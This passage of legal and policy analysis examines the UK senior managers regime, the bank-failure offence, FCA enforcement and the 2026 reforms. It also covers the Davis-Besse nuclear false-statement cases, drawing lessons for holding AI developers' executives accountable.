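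A company needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a "senior management function", such as chief executive, finance chief or head of risk. The regulator checks that the candidate is fit and proper, which covers honesty as well as competence. If a post falls vacant unexpectedly, a stand-in can fill it for up to 12 weeks without approval. The Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025) noted that the stricter conduct rules for senior managers did not apply to stand-ins, and proposed extending those rules to them. An AI law that named a responsible officer would need a similar rule for vacancies, or a developer could release a model while the post was empty.

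Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Regulators publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities" that a company must assign to somebody. The company also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. Suppose one manager's statement at a bank covers lending to small businesses and another's covers lending to multinationals. The map should show that nobody answers for loans to medium-sized companies, and the bank can fix this before any of those loans go wrong.

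Conduct rules require nearly everyone in the company, except ancillary staff, to meet basic standards such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. They may delegate, but they have to choose suitable people and oversee them.

The regime also covers employees below the senior managers who could still do serious harm, such as traders and financial advisers. Each year, their employer must assess whether they are fit for their roles and issue a certificate if they are. These certificates don't cover the company's accounts or safety, so they have little in common with the American ones.

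If a company breaks a rule, the regulators can act against a senior manager under a "duty of responsibility". They must prove that the breach occurred, that the manager was responsible for that area at the time, and that he or she did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The statement of responsibilities usually settles who was responsible, so most of the argument is about whether the manager took reasonable steps. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA emphasises "personal culpability" in the guidance on its conduct rules, including whether the conduct was deliberate.

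### The reversed burden of proof

The Commission had wanted to go further and, when a bank broke the rules, require the responsible manager to prove that he had taken reasonable steps. Parliament put this reversal of the burden of proof into the 2013 Act, but it never took effect. In October 2015, less than five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced that it would extend the regime across the financial sector and drop the reversal, which it thought disproportionate for the smaller companies the regime would now cover. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 put the burden of proof on the regulators.

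The change matters most when there are few records. If a bank's checks on suspicious payments failed for a year, and no email or minute showed what the responsible manager did about it, the manager would lose the case under the reversal, but the regulator would probably lose it under the present rule. The reversal would have given managers a strong reason to keep records, although some would no doubt have produced paperwork mainly to protect themselves. A regulator of frontier developers would often face this problem, since developers hold nearly all the evidence about how they test their models. But the reversal applied only to regulatory penalties, and a legislature would find it much harder to justify for an offence punishable by prison.

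### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Section 36 of the 2013 Act applies to senior managers of UK banks, building societies and PRA-regulated investment firms. It does not cover insurers or credit unions. A prosecutor must prove every element in the table.

| Element | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|
| Position | The defendant was a senior manager of the institution at the time. |
| Decision | The defendant took, or agreed to, a decision about how the institution or another in its group would carry on its business, or failed to take available steps to prevent that decision. |
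| Awareness | When the decision was taken, the defendant was aware of a risk that carrying it out might cause the institution to fail. |
| Conduct | In all the circumstances, the defendant's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. |
| Result | Carrying out the decision caused the institution to fail. |

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. In England and Wales, the FCA, the PRA or a government minister can bring a prosecution, and anyone else needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Treasury can impose written conditions on prosecutions by the FCA and the PRA, so ministers have some control over how those regulators use the offence.

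Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone under section 36 since it took effect in March 2016. The FCA's *Enforcement data* reports criminal charges against ten individuals in 2025/26. It does not list the offences, but it does classify open cases by subject. On 31 March 2026, the FCA had 66 open operations with a criminal element, all classified as financial crime, meaning fraud, market abuse, or weak controls against such crimes. A disastrous lending decision would not fit easily into any of those categories. The PRA can also prosecute, but no section 36 case brought by the PRA has come to light.

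One reason is that few banks have failed. Under section 36, an institution fails if it enters insolvency, if the authorities use their statutory rescue powers on it, or if the national compensation scheme treats it as unable to pay claims. Silicon Valley Bank UK met this definition in March 2023, when the Bank of England used those powers to sell it to HSBC for £1. But the trouble had started at the bank's parent in California, and section 36 covers only decisions about the business of UK institutions. A bank that gets into difficulty and agrees to a takeover by a competitor may never meet the definition, even if its managers behaved as badly as those of a bank that did.

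Causation would also be hard to prove. When the Royal Bank of Scotland collapsed in 2008, the regulator at the time attributed it to six factors, including thin capital, dependence on short-term borrowing, the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and the wider financial crisis. A prosecutor under section 36 would have to show that a particular decision caused the failure, while the defence pointed to the other five factors. Christopher Coltart, a barrister writing in the Law Gazette soon after the Act passed, thought this would be possible only in a wholly exceptional case. He also expected the decision to be hard to identify. Managers often let subordinates know what they would prefer without giving an instruction, and it is unclear when a preference becomes a decision that the manager has taken or failed to prevent.

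Section 36 requires that a manager was aware of the risk of failure, which protects the most oblivious managers. A chief executive who goes ahead with a takeover after seeing a warning that it could cause the bank to fail meets this requirement, but one who never doubted that the takeover was safe does not, even if any competent banker would have been alarmed. The Commission had complained about bank chiefs who pleaded ignorance, but ignorance is still a complete defence under section 36.

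An AI offence modelled on section 36 would apply only after a catastrophe, so a developer's executives could ignore their own safety procedures for years without committing it. Awareness of the risk might be easier to prove than in banking, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that treated extinction from AI as a risk to be reduced. But the offence would require knowing that releasing a particular model might cause a disaster, and a general belief that AI is dangerous would not be enough. To allow prosecution before a catastrophe, drafters could remove the requirement that one occur and punish the decision itself, as the law does with dangerous driving.

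### The enforcement record

In the regime's first four and a half years, the FCA opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action, according to freedom of information figures reported in Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. The law firm Ashurst obtained later figures the same way, and its *A View From The Exchange* reports that new investigations into senior managers fell almost to zero in 2024 and then recovered.

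| Period | New FCA investigations into senior managers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 |
| January to October 2024 | 1 |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | 7, including three chief executives |

The seven were among 45 people the FCA began investigating in those nine months. Ashurst suspects, from the posts they held, that they worked at smaller firms. If so, the pattern is similar to that in the US, where the SEC has brought almost no false-certification cases against executives of the largest companies. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report*, the FCA also had 22 open investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules in July 2025, but those rules cover junior staff too.

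The FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million in 2025/26, and its enforcement staff banned 12 people from some or all regulated work. At the end of that year it was investigating 218 individuals. These figures do not separate senior managers from insider dealers, fraudsters and people running unauthorised businesses, so they give only an upper limit on enforcement under the regime. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without the manager's agreement, but it did not do so in 2024/25 or 2025/26.

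Good behaviour by managers cannot fully explain the low numbers. A breach by a company covered by the regime should fall within some senior manager's area, and the FCA fined 16 firms in 2024/25 and seven in 2025/26, for a total of about £301 million. Some of the managers responsible will have taken reasonable steps, and some of the breaches will have happened before the regime covered the company. Even so, the serious breaches gave the FCA more managers to examine than it chose to investigate in 2024.

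The cases are also slow. Investigations the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average, according to Ashurst. That is long enough for managers to change jobs and for witnesses to forget who told them what. The FCA has been trying to speed up and says that, between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations reached a public outcome within 16 months. Of the 36 operations it closed in 2025/26, 16 ended with no further action.

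### Jes Staley and Carlos Abarca

The one successful action in the early years concerned Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2016, after the bank received an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit, Staley tried to have its security staff identify the author. The two regulators fined him about £642,000 in May 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not need a responsibilities map to establish who was responsible, because the conduct was Staley's own.

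Staley's later case is closer to a false certificate. In October 2019, Barclays told the FCA in a letter that Staley had not been close to Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015. Both statements were misleading. Staley had approved the letter, though he did not write it. In 2023, the FCA decided that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, and announced a £1.8 million fine and a ban from senior posts in finance. He challenged the decision, and in June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million. Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch* lists the case among the high-profile ones after which senior managers can expect continued scrutiny.

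The FCA thus punished Staley for a false statement to a regulator, although he had not signed it. It did not need a certification offence, because he already had a duty to be open with regulators. But the statement concerned his own friendships, which he knew about better than anyone. If a chief executive had relied on his engineers and approved a misleading letter about his bank's computer systems, it would have been far harder to hold him responsible.

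Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and customers lost access to their accounts or had other problems for weeks. A sister company in TSB's Spanish parent group ran the platform, relying on many subcontractors, and had told TSB that it was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Abarca had relied on this assurance without doing enough to check it or the subcontractors' readiness. In April 2023 it fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

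Abarca had accepted a written assurance from people better placed to know, as a chief executive does with a sub-certification, and nobody alleged that he had lied. Honest reliance of that kind would defeat a section 906 charge, but under the UK regime his liability depended on how carefully he had tested the assurance. The head of safety at an AI developer who accepted an outside evaluator's letter without asking which tests it had run would be in much the same position. Section 36 could not have applied to Abarca, because TSB did not fail.

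The fine was only about a six-hundredth of TSB's own penalty, so it is unlikely to have frightened many executives by itself, although they may care more about the publicity and the damage to their careers than about the money.

### Evidence on conduct

In the PRA's own evaluation of the regime, published in December 2020, more than nine in ten of those surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour. Those surveyed were companies and their managers, reporting on themselves to the regulator that supervises them. Later evidence is of the same type. The regulators asked for views on the regime in 2023 and received 140 responses. The Bank of England reports that 88% of respondents agreed that the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, 82% that individual accountability supported soundness and good conduct, and 75% that the fitness checks helped companies to appoint qualified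 people.

These answers deserve some weight because many respondents were also complaining about delays and asking for a lighter regime, so it would have suited them to say that it did not work. The answers are stronger evidence that the regime clarified who is responsible for what than that it reduced misconduct. A manager can see directly whether responsibilities are clear, but most people in a bank would not know how much misconduct there was before or after 2016.

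Several companies told the Treasury that the regime deters international candidates, particularly Americans, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). This is indirect evidence that executives take the regime seriously, though some of the reluctance may come from UK rules that delay bankers' pay, which respondents also mentioned. Deterring candidates is also a drawback, and it would matter to frontier developers, which compete internationally for a small number of senior researchers.

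Parliament applied the regime to banks several years before it covered most asset managers and brokers, so a researcher could compare changes in complaints, fines or losses across the two groups. Banks differ from brokers in many ways, and regulators were introducing other reforms at the same time, but the comparison would still provide better evidence than a survey. Other governments adopted similar regimes without such a comparison. Australia introduced one for banks in 2018 and has since extended it to insurers and pension funds, and Ireland's took effect in 2024.

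### The 2026 reforms

In April 2026, after a consultation that drew 58 responses, the government decided to remove the employers' certification rules from statute. The regulators can then write a lighter replacement in their own rulebooks. The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the whole regime while keeping individual accountability.

A large majority of respondents supported the change. Companies with many certified staff described carrying out thousands of assessments a year, and several said that the certificate had become a formality. Most respondents were financial companies and their trade associations, and the change would save the industry money, so their support is weak evidence that certification did no good. The complaint about formality is more persuasive, because it describes what happens when an organisation repeats the same statement many times and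 a different answer is unlikely. An AI regime could avoid this by asking a few people to sign when there is a real decision to make.

The reforms will also allow regulators to let companies fill some senior posts without advance approval, as long as the companies notify the regulator of the appointment. These managers will have the same duties as before. Parliament would repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, and the regulators would decide what to require in their place.

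A minority of respondents objected. Some thought that certification supports a culture of accountability below the most senior level, and that standards would diverge without it, especially at smaller companies. They also feared that companies would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company's headquarters, and that regulators would lose track of who was joining and leaving. Some argued that the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities prevent companies from obscuring who is responsible for what. The UK government replied that regulators would keep their powers to make rules and to intervene when problems emerged.

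The last of these objections is the most serious for anyone copying the regime. If companies may update their statements less often, there will be more periods when they are out of date and a manager can dispute having been in charge. The government's respondents were thinking of temporary delegations and changes in reporting lines, which seem harmless in a bank. At an AI developer that reorganises its research teams every few months, such a change might leave nobody responsible for a model.

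The Financial Services and Markets Bill had passed the House of Lords by mid-September 2026 and was before the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026) reported that a Lords committee had warned in June that the bill could weaken the regulators' own accountability to Parliament.

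On 22 October, the FCA and PRA proposed using their new freedom to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Employers would still have to check that these staff were competent and suitable. For most of them, companies would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal. The FCA estimates that the package would save companies £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of the regime's cost to them, which implies that it now costs roughly £430 million a year. Most of that cost comes from the number of people covered. A regime for a handful of frontier developers, with a few senior managers at each, would cost a tiny fraction of that.

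The FCA acknowledges that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and relies on the remaining duties of companies and senior managers to compensate. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* doubt that companies will always keep the wrong people out. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, an insurers' trade body, wants the changes sooner. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to put the new rules into effect in the second half of that year if the bill passes.

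### Who answers when a bank uses AI

British banks and insurers already use AI widely, and the senior managers regime covers that use. Companies told the regulators that existing governance, including this regime, was sufficient for the risks, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023). The regulators have broadly agreed. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*, Jessica Rusu of the FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules". The FCA and PRA also told the committee that companies did not need a dedicated senior manager for AI.

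Existing managers therefore answer for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But a manager whose department uses an AI tool remains responsible for that department's results. If a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applications, the head of lending cannot simply refer the regulator to the head of technology. This avoids the danger that a company appoints a "head of AI" with little power and everyone else stops worrying. But several people may share responsibility for one tool, each with some reason to think that another was watching it.

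The harder problem is deciding what counts as reasonable steps. Addleshaw Goddard describes a manager who approves an AI tool to handle customers' cases after a successful trial. Advisers have warned her that it may sometimes behave unpredictably, and the safeguards are imperfect. Waiting times fall from a month to two days, and in 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but it considers the point open under the present rules.

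Much would probably depend on what she did next. The duty covers stopping a breach as well as preventing one, so a manager who found the failures within days and withdrew the tool would have a far better defence than one who was not measuring errors and learned of them from a newspaper. The same would apply to an executive at a frontier developer whose model passed its safety tests and then behaved dangerously in use.

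In January 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI risks. It had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools, and that worry about personal liability might be slowing adoption. The committee asked the FCA to publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of the year, which would include how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. The Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned report on AI in retail finance, followed in July. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, it left the senior managers regime unchanged, though the firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

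The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, ahead of the committee's deadline. It consists of examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision of companies and from schemes in which they test AI with the regulator. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability as one of the guidance's three subjects, and advises companies to compare their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet them. In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026), David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought that the FCA's findings did little to clarify what it expects.

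Examples help a careful manager, but they are a weaker basis for punishment than a rule. If a manager's AI tool matches none of them, she and the regulator can disagree about which is closest, and the regulator has to prove its case. British financial regulators have applied "reasonable steps" for ten years, including in cases about failed computer systems such as TSB's, and still find the phrase difficult to apply to AI. A new AI regulator would not have those precedents to draw on.

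The regime also applies only within the financial sector. If a bank's AI tool fails because the underlying model is faulty, the bank's senior managers must explain why they relied on it, but nobody at the company that trained the model has a statement of responsibilities or answers to the FCA under the regime. The Treasury Committee wanted the authorities to bring major AI and cloud providers under separate rules for critical suppliers to the financial system. Without that or a similar measure, the bank's manager may have to answer for a model that, as Addleshaw Goddard points out, she may have no realistic way to inspect.

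## Making false safety statements a crime at nuclear plants

The UK senior managers regime lets regulators punish an executive who ran part of a bank carelessly. US nuclear law makes the company responsible for running its plant safely, and the authorities act against individuals mainly for knowingly breaking rules or misleading the regulator. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, over letters describing past inspections, even though no accident had happened. A law against false statements can therefore apply before a disaster, whereas section 36 of the UK banking law applies only after a bank has failed.

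### Duties of the company and its staff

The company licensed to run a plant, known as the licensee, answers for safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Individuals have narrower duties.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the authorities must prove | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations | The licensee | Information given to the NRC was incomplete or inaccurate in a way that mattered | Action against the company, which can lose its licence over a material false statement |
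| Section 50.5 | The licensee, its employees, contractors and suppliers | The person deliberately broke a rule or gave information known to be incomplete or inaccurate | A ban from nuclear work, another order, or a civil fine |
| Reactor operator's licence | The people licensed to operate the reactor | The operator broke an NRC requirement, deliberately or not | Action against the operator |
| Section 1001 of the federal criminal code | Anyone | The person knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement, or concealed a material fact, in a matter before a federal agency | Up to five years in prison |

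Operators have the strictest personal duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can act against them without showing deliberate misconduct, according to its *NRC Federal Register Notice of Changes 7*. Other staff fall under section 50.5, which the NRC adopted in 1991. Until then, its regulations allowed it to issue orders only to licensees, according to its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

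*Deliberate misconduct*, Section 50.5 in the Code of Federal Regulations, also covers lies told inside the industry. An engineer violates it by giving her employer information she knows is inaccurate, if the information would matter to the NRC. A contractor who misleads the licensee in the same way also violates it. A false sub-certification about safety would therefore be a violation even if the chief executive never relied on it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no equivalent rule for the statements managers sign for their superiors.

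Section 1001 is a general offence, not specific to nuclear power, so an employee of a frontier developer who lied to a federal agency about a safety test could already be prosecuted under it. It would not normally cover a lie told only to a state agency, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, so a state that wants criminal penalties for such lies needs its own offence.

### The letters about the reactor head

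The Davis-Besse reactor has a domed steel lid, called the head, that is 6.5 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, or nozzles, pass through it and hold the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes the steel if the water leaks.

In 2001, small deposits of boric acid at Oconee, a similar plant in South Carolina, turned out to be signs of cracks running around the nozzles. A nozzle cracked this way could shoot out of the head and let the coolant escape. On 3 August the NRC sent plants a bulletin about the danger. It wanted those at high risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or justify waiting. They also had to describe, in writing and under oath or affirmation, their inspections over the previous four years, including anything that had obstructed the view.

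The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling in April 2002. The appeals court's opinion in a later criminal case, attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice of Material Development* (2010), describes how the company argued for the delay. Plant staff could inspect the reactor's head only by pushing a camera through small holes around its base, and old boric acid deposits blocked much of the view.

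Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had run the 2000 inspection, wrote in his first draft that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles that year. Prasoon Goyal, who had run the 1996 inspection, doubted it. Siemaszko changed the figure to a "majority" and then, when somebody asked what that meant, to 90%. Goyal objected again, and Rodney Cook, a contractor coordinating the reply, deleted the figure, according to the court's account in *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010). The letter sent to the NRC on 4 September gave no percentage, but it assured the agency that the narrow gap above the head "does not impede visual inspection". Goyal testified that he had refused to sign the internal approval sheet until Cook and Siemaszko told him in person that there was no problem.

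The NRC was not satisfied, and David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, became more involved. On 3 October he told NRC staff that inspections had covered the whole reactor pressure vessel (RPV) head, with deposits blocking the view of only five or six nozzles. He later realised that the 1998 and 2000 inspections together had not covered the whole head, and had Siemaszko add 1996 to a table showing the condition of each nozzle. According to a footnote to the table, "the entire RPV head was inspected" that year. In his own 1996 report, Goyal had estimated that he could inspect 50% or 60% of it.

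The company's whole safety argument depended on the footnote. The company reasoned that a crack needed seven and a half years to become dangerous, so if no nozzle had been leaking in May 1996, the reactor could run safely until late 2003. That calculation had no starting point unless someone had seen the whole head in 1996.

On 30 October the company sent the NRC photographs of the head, with captions by Geisen describing them as representative. The photographs did not show the larger piles of acid. A week later Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the 1996 and 1998 videos. According to Allen Hiser of the NRC, Geisen said that the 2000 tape was even worse and that he wouldn't bother to show it. Despite this strong hint that the latest inspection had gone badly, the NRC agreed on 4 December to let the plant run until 16 February 2002, after the company had promised an earlier shutdown and a complete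 inspection.

That inspection found five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick. Workers discovered the cavity by chance, when one of the cracked nozzles moved.

An expert for the prosecution, Melvin Holmberg, later went through the inspection videos and counted how many of the 69 nozzles were visible.

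| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed | Nozzles Holmberg could see | Nozzles visible enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The NRC had asked for a "qualified visual examination", but the company reported how many nozzles it had "viewed". The company's figure for 1998 was seven too high if "viewed" meant visible at all, but 32 too high by the NRC's standard. A similar ambiguity defeated the prosecution in the Wilmington Trust case. But at Davis-Besse, the 1996 and 2000 figures were far too high under either definition, and Geisen admitted at trial that his captions were false. An AI developer that certified it had "evaluated" a model for dangerous capabilities could likewise dispute what the word meant, unless the law defined it.

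Holmberg could make his count only because the plant had kept the videos. A similar prosecution over AI tests would require developers to keep both the summary that executives read and the full records of each test, including the settings and the model's outputs.

### Two trials and an acquittal

FirstEnergy settled first, through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges as long as the defendant meets certain conditions. In the agreement, made public on 20 January 2006, the company admitted that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC (Corporate Crime Reporter, 2006). It agreed to pay $28 million, the largest fine ever imposed on a nuclear plant operator, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006).

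A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook the same month, more than four years after the letters. The first of the five counts charged them with concealing the condition of the head and the findings of past inspections. Each of the other four concerned one letter. Cook did not face the count about the photographs.

| Defendant | Part in the letters | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Cook | Coordinated the replies as a contractor | Acquitted, 2007 | None |
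| David Geisen | Approved letters, wrote the captions and briefed the NRC | Guilty on three counts, 2007 | Three years' probation, four months' home confinement, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Drafted parts of the first letter and the table of nozzles | Guilty on three counts, 2008 | Three years' probation and a $4,500 fine |

The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008) reports the home confinement. Both men also had to stay out of the nuclear industry during their probation, although Siemaszko could work in it with his probation officer's approval. Siemaszko had faced up to five years in prison and $250,000 in fines, according to Claims Journal (2008).

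Jurors do not give reasons, so we can't be sure why they acquitted Cook. The evidence about him was mixed. He had urged Goyal to sign, but he had also removed the 90% claim and added a sentence limiting the inspection to the area that was "accessible through the weep holes". He told Siemaszko and others by email that this was meant to make clear that staff had not inspected the whole head.

Geisen testified that he did not know the statements were false and had relied on people with first-hand knowledge. Prosecutors answered with documents he had received or approved. After the 2000 inspection, Siemaszko had placed a hold on restarting the reactor because of the deposits. Geisen had lifted it on the understanding that staff would clean the head, but they never fully did. In June 2001 he approved a memo acknowledging that leaks had impeded the last inspection. Goyal had also emailed him about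 the need for better access to the head. NRC investigator John Martin testified that Geisen had told him he watched the videos in August 2001, which Geisen denied.

The appeals court thought the count about the photographs was perhaps the strongest. Geisen wrote the captions himself, and said he had not consulted anyone involved in the inspections while doing so. One caption described a pile of acid as "verified" not to be active or wet. He attributed this to a conversation with Siemaszko about what somebody else had told him. The trial judge let the jury convict if Geisen either knew the truth or was wilfully blind to it, meaning he had deliberately avoided confirming what he believed was probably true. The jurors did not have to specify which. The judge later upheld their verdict, calling it "a close case".

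The evidence against Siemaszko was more direct. Eric Calhoun, a federal official investigating Siemaszko's complaint that FirstEnergy had retaliated against him as a whistleblower, asked him whether he had given the NRC inaccurate or misleading information. Calhoun testified that Siemaszko said he had, and explained that the company saw him as a hero and that he had received a $1,000 bonus. Goyal recalled Siemaszko telling him by phone, "Licensing wanted 100 percent."

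On appeal, Siemaszko argued that colleagues had repeatedly edited his drafts and that he had not reviewed the final text. Gibbons, writing for the court, replied that the law also punishes someone who wilfully causes a false statement. Jurors could find that Siemaszko knew others were relying on his misleading drafts and that he saw their changes without objecting. Section 1001 applied to him because prosecutors could combine it with a general rule against causing others to commit a crime. Several people usually write an AI developer's safety report, so a law that covered only the final signatory would miss anyone else who supplied a false test result.

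The appeals court upheld both men's convictions on 15 July 2010. One judge, Gilbert Merritt, would have given Geisen a new trial. Before the indictment, Geisen had turned down a deferred prosecution agreement that would have required him to admit knowingly causing false statements. Jurors heard that four prosecution witnesses had negotiated over similar deals, but the trial judge excluded evidence that Geisen had refused one. Merritt thought some jurors might have taken the refusal as a sign of innocence.

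Geisen then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In a brief published by NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association, his lawyers argued that thousands of mid-level managers deal with government officials every day and that the ruling exposed them to prosecution for poor preparation. The government's reply, *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer, 2010), relied on evidence that Geisen knew there was a high probability that his information was false. The trial judge had also told jurors that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough to convict. This answers most of the objection in principle, although jurors may struggle to distinguish a manager who chose not to check from one who was too busy. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2011.

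### Why the NRC's tribunal cleared Geisen

On 4 January 2006, shortly before the indictment, the NRC separately banned Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years under section 50.5, with immediate effect. He contested the ban before the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a tribunal of three administrative judges. In August 2009, after Geisen's criminal conviction, the tribunal set the ban aside by two votes to one. The five-member Commission that heads the NRC upheld that decision a year later, six weeks after the appeals court upheld the conviction.

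A conviction would normally have settled the matter, because the NRC's staff had a lower standard of proof to meet than the prosecutors. But the jury might have convicted Geisen on the basis of wilful blindness, which the NRC's own lawyers conceded section 50.5 does not cover. The tribunal therefore had to decide for itself what he had known.

The tribunal also read the evidence differently from the appeals court, which based its finding that Geisen knew partly on Martin's testimony that Geisen had watched the videos in August 2001. The tribunal's majority found this testimony "irrefutably inconsistent" with other evidence about what Geisen was doing that month, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011). The dissenting judge thought the documents Geisen admitted reading or approving were enough to prove that he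 knew. The Commission acknowledged that the tribunal could plausibly have decided either way.

The two bodies answered slightly different questions. An appeals court decides whether any reasonable jury could have convicted, assuming that the jurors believed the prosecution's witnesses. The tribunal heard five days of evidence and decided which account was more likely. Careful judges disagreed about whether Geisen knew the statements were false, even though few cases of corporate dishonesty leave such a full record of emails, drafts and videos.

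The ban had been in force for more than three and a half years when the tribunal cleared him. He could have asked for an early ruling on its immediate effect but did not. An AI regulator with the same power could remove a safety manager at once, which might be necessary if the manager was hiding a dangerous result. It could also end someone's career and later fail to prove that they had lied, so a drafter should set a short deadline for the full hearing.

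In 2014 the NRC proposed adding wilful blindness to section 50.5, so that a conviction like Geisen's would settle the NRC's parallel case. It dropped the proposal in 2015, agreeing with critics that the test was too subjective and would complicate enforcement. As a result, federal criminal law still covers some conduct that the NRC's civil rule does not. Civil rules are usually easier to break than criminal ones, so an AI law with both should at least define knowledge the same way in each.

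### Whether prosecutors aimed too low

The indictment named an engineer, a middle manager and a contractor, although all three had been working to keep the plant running for the company's benefit. Critics are largely right that senior people escaped.

Geisen's superior, Steven Moffitt, the plant's director of technical services, was one of the four prosecution witnesses who had negotiated with prosecutors to avoid charges. The NRC banned Moffitt, Geisen and Dale Miller, a compliance supervisor, for five years, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*. It also banned Siemaszko for five years and Goyal for one. The bans thus reached one level higher than the criminal charges, but none of the five was a vice-president or chief executive.

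Prosecutors do not appear to have explained publicly why they charged no one more senior, but the appeals court's reasoning suggests one possible reason. The court upheld the convictions because of what each man personally had written, approved, seen or heard. When Geisen complained that prosecutors were attributing to him everything the company knew, the court listed the particular reports and emails that had reached him. To convict a vice-president, prosecutors would have needed similar evidence about that person.

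Geisen had told an investigator that the plant's vice-president was "very upset" when the first letter failed to satisfy the NRC, and Moffitt testified that the consequences of shutting down in December would have been "quite severe". The court treated this pressure from above as evidence of Geisen's motive to lie, which helped to convict him. It did not implicate the executives, because wanting a plant to stay open is not a crime.

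The company's approval process also let everyone rely on somebody else's signature, which kept senior people at a distance from what the letters said. Each letter had a "green sheet" that the responsible staff signed to show they had reviewed it. Geisen signed the sheet for the first letter twice, once for himself and once on Moffitt's behalf. He said that in his own review he looked for sections on the plant's design, made sure they sounded right and checked that the appropriate staff had signed.

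A personal certificate might have changed this if it had covered the executive's own acts, as much of the section 302 certificate does. If the vice-president had been required to certify that he had read the reports of all three inspections and asked the people who carried them out whether the letter was accurate, he would have either learned of Goyal's estimate of 50% or 60% or knowingly signed a false statement. A general certificate that the letter was accurate to the best of his knowledge would have achieved much less. An AI certificate should also forbid one person to sign for another.

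The treatment of Goyal shows another weakness. He repeatedly challenged the claims about the inspections in writing and at first refused to sign. After he gave in, the company fired him, the NRC banned him, and prosecutors made him sign a deferred prosecution agreement. This is legally defensible because he approved a letter he thought was misleading. But his objections did not reach the NRC in time, and an engineer in his position needs a safe way to send them there. A signing regime for AI developers could require the company to attach any sub-certifier's unresolved objections to the certificate.

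### What changed after 2002

The main safety improvements came well before the prosecutions. Davis-Besse replaced the damaged head and stayed shut until March 2004. In February 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor heads at plants of the same general type, replacing the case-by-case negotiation that had let Davis-Besse delay its inspection. The indictments came almost three years after that order, so they cannot have caused either change.

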